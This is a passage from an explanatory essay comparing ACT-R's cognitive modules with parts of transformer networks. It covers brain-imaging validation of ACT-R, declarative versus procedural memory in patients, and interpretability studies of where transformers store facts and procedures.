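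When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, which rotate the running vector's axes and then swap some of the coordinates, accuracy was nearly perfect only after the model was trained, and it roughly followed the model's own ability at the task, as a genuine finding should. But they admit that they have no principled argument for this restriction. Some features seem to be non-linear, and a linear search would miss them. Even the linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network itself did at the task, so they may have contributed to the accuracy themselves.

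Another safeguard is to test the mapping on inputs that were not used to fit it. When the researchers tested a complicated mapping on new names, its accuracy was low, because it worked as a lookup table and so did not generalise. A claim to have found the imaginal module should therefore rest on a linear mapping, or at least a simple one, fitted on some numbers and tested on others. The same procedure should fail on an untrained copy of the network. A positive result that met these conditions would be fairly strong evidence. After a negative result, the module might still exist in a form too complicated for the method to find.

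### The full test

The most direct test would run an ACT-R model and a network side by side. The researcher would write the ACT-R model of equation solving first and not change it, because adjusting its rules afterwards could make almost any mapping seem to fit. The researcher would then use one set of equations to find a candidate state in the network for each buffer. On new equations, the researcher would swap the content of each module in turn, in both systems, and compare the answers.

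For the base equation 7x + 3 = 38, the predictions might look like this:

| Module | What the researcher swaps in | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 52 in place of 38 | (52 − 3) / 7 = 7 |
| Imaginal | The intermediate result 42 in place of 35 | 42 / 7 = 6 |
| Goal | "Multiply by 7" in place of "divide by 7" | 35 × 7 = 245 |
| Retrieval | The fact 63 / 7 = 9 in place of 35 / 7 = 5 | 9 |

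The source for the goal could be an equation such as x/7 + 3 = 8, where the last step is to multiply by 7. If the researcher asks for the value of 7x, the network should still answer 35 after the retrieval swap, because that swap changes only the recalled fact. After the imaginal swap, it should answer 42.

The table applies to an ACT-R model that keeps the choice of operation in the goal buffer and does not check a retrieved fact against the request. A model with other rules might give a different answer or get stuck, so the researcher has to run the ACT-R model on every swap instead of guessing what it would do.

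Swapping two modules at once would be a harder test. If the researcher swaps 42 into the imaginal module and "multiply by 7" into the goal module, the network should answer 294, which neither swap would produce alone. The number of directions the researcher has to replace for each module would roughly measure how wide its buffer is.

Production rules are not the content of any buffer, so the researcher would test for them separately, again by ablation. Removing the components that handle an added number should stop the network from solving either 7x + 3 = 38 or 4x + 9 = 21, but leave it able to solve 7x = 35 and to answer 38 − 3.

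No published study seems to have run this test on a transformer, though one may exist. *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*, by Leshinskaya and Webb, describes a symposium with a similar aim at the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 annual conference. One speaker, Jiahai Feng, used causal interventions to study how language models keep track of which person in a text has which job. But none of the talk abstracts mentions ACT-R. The evidence on the four predictions comes from separate studies, most of them designed to answer other questions.

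## Brain imaging: how ACT-R's modules were tested in people

The human brain is the only system in which researchers have compared ACT-R's modules with physical parts. They turned to it because response times alone did not constrain their models enough. Borst, Nijboer and colleagues (2015), in *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition*, describe an ACT-R model of multitasking with 20 responses per trial. Any other model that gave the same responses at the same times would fit the behaviour equally well, even if it used the modules in a different order between responses. *Using fMRI to Constrain Theories of Cognition* calls this "model mimicry" and argues that brain imaging can help by providing further measurements on which such models may differ.

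Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons by several seconds. Since 2003, Anderson's group has had a way to convert a module's activity into a predicted fMRI signal and a list of brain regions in which to look for it, both of which they needed to test ACT-R with a scanner.

### From a module's timetable to a brain signal

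When an ACT-R model solves a problem, it produces a timetable for each module. The declarative module might be at work from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds after an equation appears, and again from 2.2 to 2.7 seconds. Anderson and colleagues turn such timetables into a demand function, *D(t)*, which is the probability that the module is engaged at time *t*. They assume that each moment of engagement sets off the same slow response in blood oxygen:

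$$H(t) = m\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{a} e^{-t/s}$$

Here *t* is the time since the module was engaged, *m* sets the height of the response, *s* stretches or compresses it in time, and *a* determines how steeply it rises and falls. The power term makes the curve climb at first, and the exponential term then brings it down. The slope is zero where *a/t* = 1/*s*, so the peak comes at *t* = *as*. In one experiment the researchers used *a* = 7 and *s* = 0.63 seconds, which puts the peak 4.41 seconds after the module was engaged.

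The predicted signal is the sum of the responses to all earlier moments of engagement, an operation known as convolution:

$$B(t) = \int_0^t D(x)\, H(t-x)\, dx$$

Because the responses add up, a module that is busy for twice as long produces twice as much signal in total. An equation that needs two arithmetic facts should therefore produce about twice as much total signal in the retrieval region as an equation that needs one, if each fact takes equally long to retrieve.

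The curve is also wide. With the values above, it stays over half its peak from about 2.7 to 6.7 seconds after the activity, so two retrievals a second apart merge into a single hump. A scanner therefore cannot follow ACT-R's 50-millisecond cycle. At best, it shows how much work a module did over a problem and, if the problem lasts long enough, roughly when. The theory predicts the signal's timing and the differences between conditions, but not the signal's absolute strength, because the researchers estimate *m* from the data.

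### Four central regions

Anderson's group paired the four central modules with these regions:

| Module | Brain region | What should increase its activity |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative (retrieval) | Lateral inferior prefrontal cortex, towards the front and side of the brain | Slower or more frequent retrievals |
| Imaginal | Posterior parietal cortex, towards the upper back | More changes to the problem representation |
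| Goal | Anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes | More changes of control state |
| Procedural | Head of the caudate nucleus, in the basal ganglia deep inside the brain | More rules fired |

The regions are small. In *The Neural Correlates of Problem States*, an imaging study of multitasking, the prefrontal and parietal regions are boxes of 15 by 15 by 12 millimetres. Each region is better understood as an indicator of its module's activity than as the place where all the module's work happens. Anderson and colleagues think the prefrontal region holds the cues for a memory search, rather than the facts themselves, while the search goes on elsewhere in the brain, so a slow retrieval keeps the region active for longer. Borst and colleagues likewise claim only that a region is active whenever its module is, which allows other regions to be active too.

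The most useful experiments change a task in a way that should affect only one module. The prefrontal region, unlike the other three, tended to respond to changes in fan, the delay since learning and how often people had repeated a fact. In ACT-R, all of these affect retrieval time. In another memory experiment, people either saw a pair of items or constructed it by completing fragments. The prefrontal region responded equally in both cases, while the parietal region responded more when people had to construct the pair. These results look like a double dissociation between retrieval and problem representation, though they show it in brain activity rather than in what people lose after brain damage.

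Other researchers think that the prefrontal region selects among memories once they have come to mind. Anderson and colleagues answer that selection and retrieval are not separate in ACT-R, where a harder selection simply means a longer retrieval. They may be right, but then evidence of selection in this region cannot count against the theory.

The case for the goal region, the anterior cingulate, is weaker. In rival theories, this region detects errors or conflict between possible responses. But Anderson and colleagues point out that it responds more when a problem takes more mental steps, even before any response and on trials without errors. They admit, however, that its activity often looks just like that of the other three regions, and that the one consistent difference is that practice does not reduce it. Studies of patients with damage there have produced conflicting results on whether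 they lose the ability to adjust to a task's demands.

The caudate has the weakest evidence of the four regions. In simple experiments, the number of rules fired predicts its activity well, but the other regions show much the same pattern. In more complex experiments, its activity differs from theirs, with a burst at the boundaries between tasks, but there the number of rules fired fails to predict it. Most other research links the caudate to learning from reward, and Anderson and colleagues list how the two accounts connect as an open question.

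### Children learning algebra

One successful test was a study of children learning algebra. The children, aged 11 to 14, had a day of private tutoring on simple equations and then practised on a computer for an hour a day over five days. The equations took no steps (1x + 0 = 4), one step (3x + 0 = 12) or two steps (7x + 1 = 29) to solve. The researchers scanned the children's brains on the first and last days of practice.

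The children got faster at about the same rate as an ACT-R model. By the fifth day, a two-step equation took them about as long as a one-step equation had on the first day. In the model, the speed-up came partly from new rules and partly from faster retrieval of facts.

The model also made two distinctive predictions about the scans. An equation like 1x + 0 = 4 requires almost no retrieval, so the prefrontal region should hardly respond to it. Practice should make retrieval faster without changing the strategy, so the anterior cingulate should respond as much on the last day as on the first. Both predictions were correct. Of the 24 ways to pair the four modules with the four regions, the one Anderson's group had proposed fitted best.

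This is good evidence that the regions do somewhat different things and that ACT-R captures some of the differences. It is weaker than it may seem, though, because all four regions responded more to harder equations and most responded less after practice, which a theory based only on "mental effort" would also predict. Apart from the two results above, the differences between regions were subtle. The brain data appeared in 2004 and Anderson's model of them in 2005, so "predicted" here means that the results follow from the model. Anderson and others may not have committed to them in advance.

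### Letting the data choose the regions

Anderson's group had chosen brain regions from the literature, adjusted them slightly with experience, and tested whether each behaved like a module. Borst and colleagues considered this too subjective, so they searched the whole brain for the places whose activity best followed each module's predicted signal.

Because a single task model might be wrong, the researchers used an earlier analysis by Borst and Anderson that pooled five datasets, covering memory for pairs, algebra, information processing and multitasking. For most modules, they started from the best-matching point and added neighbouring points until the region contained 100. This more objective check covered five modules but left out the goal and procedural modules, which had the two weakest of the central pairings.

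Declarative memory and the imaginal module, which Borst and colleagues call the problem state, matched overlapping brain regions. The predicted signals of both matched activity around the inferior frontal gyrus and in the anterior cingulate, the proposed location of the goal module. Only the imaginal module also matched a large area around the intraparietal sulcus, in the parietal lobe. To separate the two, the researchers looked for places where one module's signal explained more of the activity than the other's. This gave a frontal region for declarative memory and a parietal one for the imaginal module, close to the original proposal. But the method picks out the places where the modules differ most, so its result can obscure how much they overlap.

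Borst and colleagues then tested the new regions on two datasets they had not used to choose those regions. They insist on this separation because a model used to locate a region will tend to fit it.

The first dataset came from "pyramid" problems, in which 4 $ 3 means 4 + 3 + 2, and people had to find the missing number. The researchers adjusted their model to match people's response times, but not their brain scans. The second dataset came from much harder tasks. People tracked a moving dot, counted high tones, or watched a stream of letters and judged whether each matched the one two back. In some trials they did two of these at once. For this dataset, the researchers used a model built for an earlier experiment without changing it.

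The table shows how far each region's centre moved between the old mapping and the new one, calculated from the published coordinates. It also gives the share of the variation in the brain signal that the model explained in the new regions (*R*²):

| Module | Distance moved | Pyramid problems | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginal | 22 mm | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Declarative | 9 mm | 0.82 | 0.26 |
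| Manual (right hand) | 11 mm | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Visual | 41 mm | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Aural | 10 mm | not tested | 0.63 |

The model did well on the pyramid problems. On multitasking, it matched the broad pattern of people's errors and response times, as well as activity in the brain region for the right hand, but its predictions for the two central modules failed.

The main prediction that failed came from one of ACT-R's firmest commitments, that the imaginal buffer holds one chunk. A person who counts tones while remembering letters should therefore have to keep moving the count and the letters in and out of declarative memory, making both regions much more active. The scans showed no such rise. The imaginal region was, if anything, less active when people combined these tasks, and counting tones alone did not seem to involve it at all.

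Borst and colleagues suspect that people kept count by silently repeating the number. If so, the task model was wrong, but the result is not evidence against the one-chunk buffer. This explanation is plausible, though it conveniently protects the theory. A new experiment could test it, for example by preventing people from repeating the number. Either way, the scans revealed a mistake that was not apparent from the behavioural data.

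Borst and colleagues also concluded that ACT-R needs a further module for visual and spatial processing, because the old and new visual regions responded to different things. The old region, on the underside of the brain, responded to the letters but hardly at all to the moving dot, while the new one, nearer the back, responded to the dot but not to the letters. This fits a well-known division in the visual system between identifying objects and locating them.

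### Testing the connections

All of these studies examine what each region does. ACT-R and related architectures also specify which parts communicate directly, and a separate group of studies has tested those specifications for the Common Model of Cognition.

The method is dynamic causal modelling. Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, give its basic equation as

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = Ay + Cx$$

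where *y* lists the activity of the brain regions, *x* lists the inputs from outside, such as the start of a stimulus, and *C* says how strongly each input drives each region. The matrix *A* says how strongly each region drives each of the others. An entry of zero means no connection, so each theory of the brain's wiring corresponds to a different pattern of zeros. The researchers estimate the remaining entries from the scans, convert the modelled activity into a predicted signal, and compare how well the theories fit, with a penalty for complexity.

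In *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data* (2021), Stocco, Sibert and colleagues applied this to 200 people performing seven tasks. They assigned one brain area to each of the Common Model's five components and compared the model's connections between these areas with six alternatives from neuroscience. In three alternatives, the areas communicate through a single hub area, which is the prefrontal cortex (working memory), the temporal lobe (long-term memory) or the basal ganglia (procedural memory). The other three are hierarchies that run from perception to action, with the basal ganglia at a different point in each. The Common Model outperformed all six alternatives on every task and overall.

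Sibert and colleagues then tested whether the same wiring fits brain activity at rest. They scanned 168 people for 14 minutes on each of two days while they did no task. In place of stimuli, the models fed slow waves of several frequencies into every region. This was a hard test of the wiring, because the waves might have explained each region's activity without the connections. The Common Model again ranked first among the models compared. The strengths of its connections at rest correlated at 0.83 with those during tasks, about the same as the correlation between one task and another.

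The odds in favour of the Common Model over each rival exceeded 10<sup>250</sup> to 1. These odds are less decisive than they look, because evidence multiplies across people, and an average factor of about 31 per person is enough to produce them. When the researchers allowed wiring to differ between people, the probability that the Common Model was the most common pattern was 96.4%. Both figures only compare the Common Model with its six rivals, so it could beat them all and still be a poor model. Sibert and colleagues call it "only the best model of those that we have tested so far".

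This result is not a clear success for ACT-R either. The Common Model's wiring is close to that of the prefrontal hub, with an extra direct connection between perception and action. One of the models it outperformed, the basal ganglia hub, has the wiring that Sibert and colleagues attribute to Anderson's 2007 book, and it resembles ACT-R's rule that modules communicate through the procedural module. They caution that none of the rival models is an exact version of ACT-R. Still, the result supports the family of theories more than it supports the member that most strictly routes communication through one module. The two lines of research also treat the prefrontal cortex differently, one as a measure of retrieval and the other as working memory, so their successes can't simply be combined.

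The basal ganglia may have a more complicated role than any of these diagrams shows. *The Role of The Basal Ganglia in the Human Cognitive Architecture* compared models in which the basal ganglia influence the prefrontal cortex directly with models in which they modulate the influence of other regions. A mixture of the two fitted best, and which type fitted better on its own depended on the task.

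Researchers can depend less on a short list of rival models by starting from the data. In *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021) used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's. Using the same task data, they obtained a network that shared many connections with the Common Model. That is reassuring, but researchers still had to decide which brain areas counted as the model's components. In the resting-state study, for example, they located procedural memory by looking up "learning" in a database of published scans, and perception covered only vision. *Opportunities and Challenges in Applying Generative Methods* (2024) adds that as the Common Model gains components, researchers will need other methods to handle it and will still need a way to compare the alternatives.

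### How much can a scanner establish?

Even a perfect match between a module and a region would only be a correlation. The region might perform the module's function, supply it with information or respond to its results. The "causal" in dynamic causal modelling refers to the structure of the model, and the researchers did not interfere with anyone's brain.

Injury and disease provide some causal evidence. Prefrontal damage impairs memory, which fits the pairing of ACT-R's retrieval module with the prefrontal cortex. Parkinson's disease disrupts the basal ganglia. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI* used the Common Model's wiring to study people with the disease and found altered influence from that region. But the disease has many other effects, and a change in connectivity at rest does not show that patients have lost their production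 rules.

*How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* argues that imaging can test a cognitive theory only when the theory comes with additional, explicit claims about the brain. To its credit, ACT-R makes such claims by pairing modules with brain regions. But when a prediction fails, a defender can blame the pairing as well as the task model.

Imaging has nevertheless changed the theory. Anderson and colleagues say that they separated the goal and imaginal modules partly because of brain data. The same data therefore cannot independently confirm the separation, and it would be wrong to say that all of ACT-R's modules came from behavioural psychology and were only later found in the brain.

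### Is ACT-R the best-validated theory of cognition?

Some of ACT-R's supporters accept that many models can fit response times. They argue that ACT-R stands out because researchers use the same modules and equations, with much the same settings, for many different tasks, which leaves less room to invent a convenient mechanism for each experiment. Borst and colleagues note that the ACT-R website lists over 1,000 papers that use or discuss the theory, more than 60 of them on predicting brain activity. Other architectures have had far fewer direct comparisons with human data.

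The title would surprise many cognitive scientists. Perhaps a hundred researchers use ACT-R regularly, and a student can complete a doctorate in computational cognitive science without hearing of it in a course. Sceptics say that if ACT-R were a good general theory of the mind, the field would have adopted it, as physicists adopted the standard model. They think nobody yet knows enough to write such a theory, and that being ahead of the few other attempts is not much of an achievement.

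Supporters can partly explain ACT-R's limited popularity. Its standard software is written in Lisp, a programming language few students now learn, and its classic experiments use letters and numbers on a screen, which puts off people who study anything else. Popularity is also a poor measure of truth. A more worrying complaint is that models of different tasks often can't be merged into one model that does them all, even when they share an architecture, though this was much of the point of a unified theory.

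*The Past, Present, and Future of Cognitive Architectures* recommends judging a model by its simplicity and predictive ability as well as its fit. ACT-R's predictive record is mixed. The multitasking study was an unusually fair test because the researchers fixed everything beforehand, and the predictions for the central modules failed. Still, ACT-R probably has the most detailed experimental record of any theory of the whole mind, so it is reasonable to use it, but only as a source of hypotheses about a neural network.

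### From scanners to networks

Some of these experiments would work on a transformer with little change. A researcher could give a model a list of facts in which some people appear once and others several times, and look for components that respond to fan but not to the number of steps in a problem. Comparing how the model reads a pair with how it constructs one could help find an equivalent of the imaginal module.

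The demand function is harder to apply to a standard transformer because transformers have no equivalent of the time a module spends working. If the model writes out its reasoning, the number of tokens at which a component matters could stand in for that time.

In most other respects, a network is easier to study than a brain. Researchers can record every unit at every step, with no delay or blurring. They have an exact wiring diagram, so they don't need to infer from slow signals which parts could communicate, and they can block a single path between two heads to see whether the model relies on it. Above all, they can damage a part and then restore it. This lets them test whether facts and procedures can fail separately in a transformer without waiting for patients with the right injuries, as neuroscientists mostly have to do.

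## Facts and procedures: does a transformer store them in different parts?

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished "knowing that" from "knowing how". Someone may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and know how to read a map. *The Role of the Thalamus in Declarative and Procedural Linguistic Memory Processes* recounts how psychologists later turned this into a distinction between declarative and procedural memory. ACT-R gives each its own module. If any of ACT-R's divisions carries over to transformers, this is a good candidate, because the evidence for it in people comes from studies of brain damage as well as brain scans.

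### Two memory systems in people

In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that patients with amnesia could learn to read mirror-reversed text, although they had no memory of the training. Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, found something similar with a guessing task. Participants saw a combination of cues, guessed which of two outcomes would follow, and learned whether they were right. Each cue made an outcome more likely but did not guarantee it, so remembering individual trials helped little. The amnesic patients improved from 50% correct to about 65%, at the same rate as healthy people.

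This alone could mean that guessing tasks are less demanding than remembering. But Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, found the reverse pattern in patients with Parkinson's disease, who failed to learn such a task but remembered the training session normally. Together, the two results form a double dissociation. Amnesia results from damage around the hippocampus and in the middle of the brain, while Parkinson's disease disrupts the striatum. The striatum includes the caudate, the region Anderson's group pairs with ACT-R's procedural module.

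Imaging gave that pairing only weak support, so the patient results are important evidence for it. But they don't show that the striatum contains if-then rules, because participants learned the task from feedback, and most researchers already thought that the striatum learns from reward.

The split is also less clear than the 1996 result suggests. Price, in *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, found that healthy older adults also did badly on a task of this type, and concluded that people partly rely on conscious reasoning to solve it. Only the Parkinson's patients did badly on a second task, which seemed to depend on unconscious learning. Another study, *Intact Acquisition and Short-Term Retention of Non-Motor Procedural Learning in Parkinson's Disease*, reports in its title that such patients learned a procedure normally. On the other hand, *The Facilitation of Cognitive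 Procedures* describes people who got faster at comparing members of a category they had practised, even when they could not recall the category's name. The two kinds of memory probably depend on partly different systems in people, though few tasks use only one of them.

### MLP layers as a store of facts

For several years, the usual account of transformers has been that the MLP layers store facts and attention moves information around. It began with Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who pointed out that an MLP has the form of a memory. Each neuron compares the running vector with its incoming weights, which act as a key. The better the match, the more of its outgoing weights, the value, it adds to the stream. (These keys and values are not the ones in attention.)

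To see what the keys respond to, the researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. Graduate students found at least one pattern in every neuron's fragments. For example, one neuron responded to military text that ended in "base" or "bases", and another to text about television programmes. In the upper layers, a neuron's value also tended somewhat to favour the word that came next in such fragments. Its top prediction matched that word for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

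But these are patterns in text, and a neuron that detects one and promotes a certain next word resembles an if-then rule as much as a fact, so the study can't show whether MLPs are closer to ACT-R's declarative memory or its procedural memory. Single neurons also didn't behave like ACT-R's chunks. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's top prediction.

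In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied facts directly using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original activity at one place in the network at a time to see where this brought the answer back.

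Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the MLPs' output at the last token of the subject ("Needle") recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's output there recovered at most 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject as the model processes the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant information to the position where the model produces its answer.

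They tested this by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats an MLP's second table of weights, *W*, as a memory that turns a key *k* into a value *v* = *Wk*. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the researchers find the key that the subject produces, *k*<sub>\*</sub>, and search for a value, *v*<sub>\*</sub>, that would make the model answer "Paris". They then change the weights to

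$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

For the key *k*<sub>\*</sub>, the fraction equals *v*<sub>\*</sub> − *Wk*<sub>\*</sub>, the difference between the new value and the old one, so the edited memory returns exactly *v*<sub>\*</sub>. The matrix *C* summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and including it minimises the disturbance to other memories. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

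Later papers have kept this view. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on a newer model, Gemma-2-2B, and used the results to choose which MLP layers to edit. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) mentions "a knowledge retrieval module" as one interpretation of the MLP layer.

### Editing a fact does not show where it was

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that edits do not work best in the layers where tracing locates the fact. This weakens the support that successful edits seemed to give the tracing. The study tested 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers well outside the range that researchers usually edit. At the usual layer for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13).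 The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible change at every layer tested except the last. A likely reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at almost any layer can add a strong enough signal for "Paris" to outweigh "Seattle", even if the old fact is still stored where it was.

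The result from Hase and colleagues removes much of the support that editing seemed to give to the idea that MLPs store facts. If a researcher can insert a fact into a layer that did not appear to hold it, inserting one into an MLP is poor evidence that MLPs normally store facts. The result does not show that facts are stored elsewhere, because the study traced and edited only MLPs. The tracing results are better evidence that MLPs store facts, but without a matching test of procedures, they are at most half of a double dissociation.

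### Training one part at a time

In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both halves on a small transformer (8 layers, 25 million parameters) so that they could control everything it learned.

The "facts" were 196,000 sequences of 64 random tokens. Nothing in a random sequence helps to predict the next token, so the network could only memorise the sequences, and the researchers could measure in bits how much it had memorised. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, encoding a token takes 11 bits if all are equally likely. If the trained network gives the right token a probability of one half, encoding it takes 1 bit, so the network has memorised 10 bits about that token.

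The procedures were two ways of exploring a graph, a set of 32 points with lines between some of them. The prompt listed the lines and named a start and a target. In breadth-first search, the network had to visit all the points one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on. In depth-first search, it had to follow one path as far as possible before backing up. In both cases the network wrote out the lines it followed, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole list was right. The test graphs were new, so memorising the training examples would not have been enough.

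Peng and colleagues first trained the whole network on the sequences and breadth-first search together. It reached 93.25% on the search and memorised 3.6 bits per parameter, about as much as a network of this size can hold. They then froze all but one component and trained it on either depth-first search or new random sequences. The components were the MLPs and two parts of attention: the query-key weights (QK), which determine where the network attends, and the value-output weights (VO), which determine what it copies from there.

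The MLPs have almost four times as many weights as QK or VO, so the researchers also trained the MLPs in two restricted ways, each with about as many adjustable weights as QK or VO. One trained a random sample of neurons, and the other (LoRA) trained a compact correction to the MLP weights.

| Part trained | Weights trained | New procedure: answers fully right | Old facts kept after learning it | New facts: bits per trained weight |
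|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 4.2 million | about 91.2% | 54% | 1.54 |
| VO | 4.2 million | about 91.2% | 19% | 2.30 |
| MLP | 15.7 million | 90.5% | 28% | 2.80 |
| MLP, size-matched | 4.2 million | 86.1–86.5% | 26–39% | 2.60–2.70 |

The attention parts were best at learning the new procedure, and the MLPs were best at learning new facts. Peng and colleagues fairly call this a double dissociation, but the evidence is stronger for facts than for the procedure. The MLPs beat both attention parts on facts whether or not the researchers matched the parts for size. On the procedure, the full MLPs came within a percentage point of attention, and the gap grew to about five points only when the researchers limited the MLPs' size.

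The forgetting results were less expected. QK and VO learned the procedure equally well, but training VO erased about four fifths of the old facts, while training QK erased less than half. Training VO also damaged old facts more than training the MLPs did, even though VO was worse at storing new ones. If damage to a memory simply reflected how much of it a component stored, training the MLPs should have caused the most.

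Learning new facts ruined breadth-first search whichever component the researchers trained, because one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong. When given the correct steps so far and asked only for the next token, the network was right 49.0% of the time after MLP training, 22.8% after QK training and almost never after VO training. Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, after size-matched training on a sample of MLP neurons. These results fit the idea that the search depended more on attention than on the MLPs.

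### Storage and access

Training one component while the others stay fixed shows what it can learn, which may differ from what it did in the original network. To find out what a component originally did, Peng and colleagues reset it to random weights, retrained the whole network, and measured how much of each ability returned. They could not use ablation because removing any one component destroyed both abilities.

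Every version of the network eventually recovered on breadth-first search, so the comparison is between their recovery speeds. Recovery was fastest after an MLP reset, slower after a VO reset, slower still after a QK reset, and slowest after a reset of all of attention. Since the MLPs learn procedures less well than attention does, the fast recovery after the MLP reset suggests that most of the skill had survived in attention.

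To test where facts are stored, the researchers trained a network only on random sequences, reset one component, and retrained the network on 10% of those sequences. They then tested it on the other 90%. A random sequence contains no information about the others, so anything the network recalled from the 90% must have survived outside the reset component, and the retraining could only have restored access to it.

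If a library loses its catalogue, the staff could relearn where a tenth of the books are, work out the shelving system from those, and find many of the others. If the library loses the books themselves, buying back a tenth of them will not return the rest.

With a light load of sequences, resetting QK left 42% of the untrained material recoverable, and resetting VO left 35%. Resetting the MLPs left none, to two decimal places, even though QK or VO alone could have held everything. Peng and colleagues conclude that the MLPs are the preferred store and that QK and VO mainly provide access to it.

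The zero under the light load does not rule out that attention stored some facts. In a heavier condition, the sequences filled the estimated combined capacity of the MLPs and QK. If the network learned them all, at least a fifth of the information must have been outside the MLPs, yet only 0.08% came back after an MLP reset. The method can evidently miss most of what survives, perhaps because the MLPs also help to read it out. The results for QK and VO are safer, because material that came back cannot have depended on the weights the researchers had erased.

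A further experiment supports the split. The researchers repeated the training on depth-first search but mixed in 1% of the old sequences (replay). Replay raised the share of old facts the network could still recall from 19% to 76% with VO training, from 54% to 80% with QK training, and from 28% to 56% with MLP training. Since 99% of the old sequences were not replayed, the network can't have relearned most of what it regained. Much of what VO training had seemed to erase was therefore still stored, but the network had lost access to it. MLP training also caused some loss of access, but more of its loss seems to have been permanent.

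It makes sense that VO would matter for access. An MLP can continue a memorised sequence only if its input identifies that sequence, and this information has to come from earlier tokens, through attention. If VO starts to copy those tokens in a different form, the MLP's input may no longer match anything it has stored. Peng and colleagues leave open whether VO has a larger role in access than QK or is merely easier to disrupt.

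The researchers found much the same pattern when they repeated the training with about a third as much to memorise, enough to fill only half of the network's estimated capacity. This suggests that the pattern didn't arise just because the network was full and any change would overwrite something.

### A pretrained language model

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, again one component at a time. The procedural tasks were to predict a program's output, to turn a dialogue into a command for other software, and to answer from a passage even when it contradicted what the model had learned. The factual task was to memorise about 15,000 answers to general-knowledge questions.

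| Task | QK | VO | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 29.4% | 29.2% | 21.1% |
| Turning dialogue into commands | 55.6% | 53.5% | 41.3% |
| Answering from the passage | 91.7% | 94.5% | 80.7% |
| Memorising new facts | 1.0% | 30.0% | 92.2% |

The procedural gap is much larger here than in the small network. Size cannot explain it, because the MLPs did worse despite being far larger than the attention parts. Size may explain some of the gap in memorising facts, since this experiment had no size-matched version.

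After learning to predict programs' output, Qwen kept 67% of its earlier factual answers when the researchers trained QK, 33% when they trained VO and 7% when they trained the MLPs. VO training was therefore less harmful than MLP training, whereas in the small network without replay it was more harmful. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic tasks also use stored knowledge, so they act as mild replay and preserve access to that knowledge. This is plausible, since 1% replay had produced the same order in the small network, but they did not test the explanation in Qwen.

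### What MLPs learn from data without facts

If MLPs only stored facts, training them on data without facts should not help. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Procedural Pretraining*. They first trained transformers on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or balancing brackets. They then kept either the attention weights or the MLP weights, reset the rest, and trained the network on something else.

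In very small networks, most of the benefit of preliminary training came from the attention weights. One test was to find the value paired with a given marker in a list of 30 pairs. A network without preliminary training scored 11%. A network first trained to remove duplicates scored 19% if the researchers kept all its weights, and 89% if they kept only its attention weights. The MLPs had apparently learned something that interfered with this task. However, for adding numbers written backwards, keeping the MLPs or the whole network worked better than keeping attention alone.

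Results from larger networks trained on ordinary text fit less well with the idea that MLPs store facts. Keeping attention helped most for pure computer code, as that idea would suggest, but keeping the MLPs helped most for English, even though the preliminary data had contained no words and no facts about the world. A network with these MLPs needed only 42% of the usual amount of text to reach the same performance, and it did better on a test of grammar.

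Jiang and colleagues do not know what the MLPs had learned, but it was closer to know-how than to a collection of facts. In the small networks, shuffling the weights within each layer removed most of the benefit, so the benefit depended on the precise structure of the weights and not just their general size.

### Irregular verbs and expert routing

The distinction between facts and procedures might also appear within the MLPs. Mixture-of-experts models split each MLP into experts, and a router assigns tokens to them. The router might send tokens that require facts to some experts and tokens that require procedures to others.

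Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi (2026), in *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, looked for this division in an English and German model with 86 million parameters. They drew on neuroscientist Michael Ullman's theory that people recall irregular forms such as "went" from declarative memory but build regular ones such as "walked" with procedural memory. They compared how the model's router treated three types of word: irregular forms; regular forms and auxiliary verbs; and words that join or head clauses.

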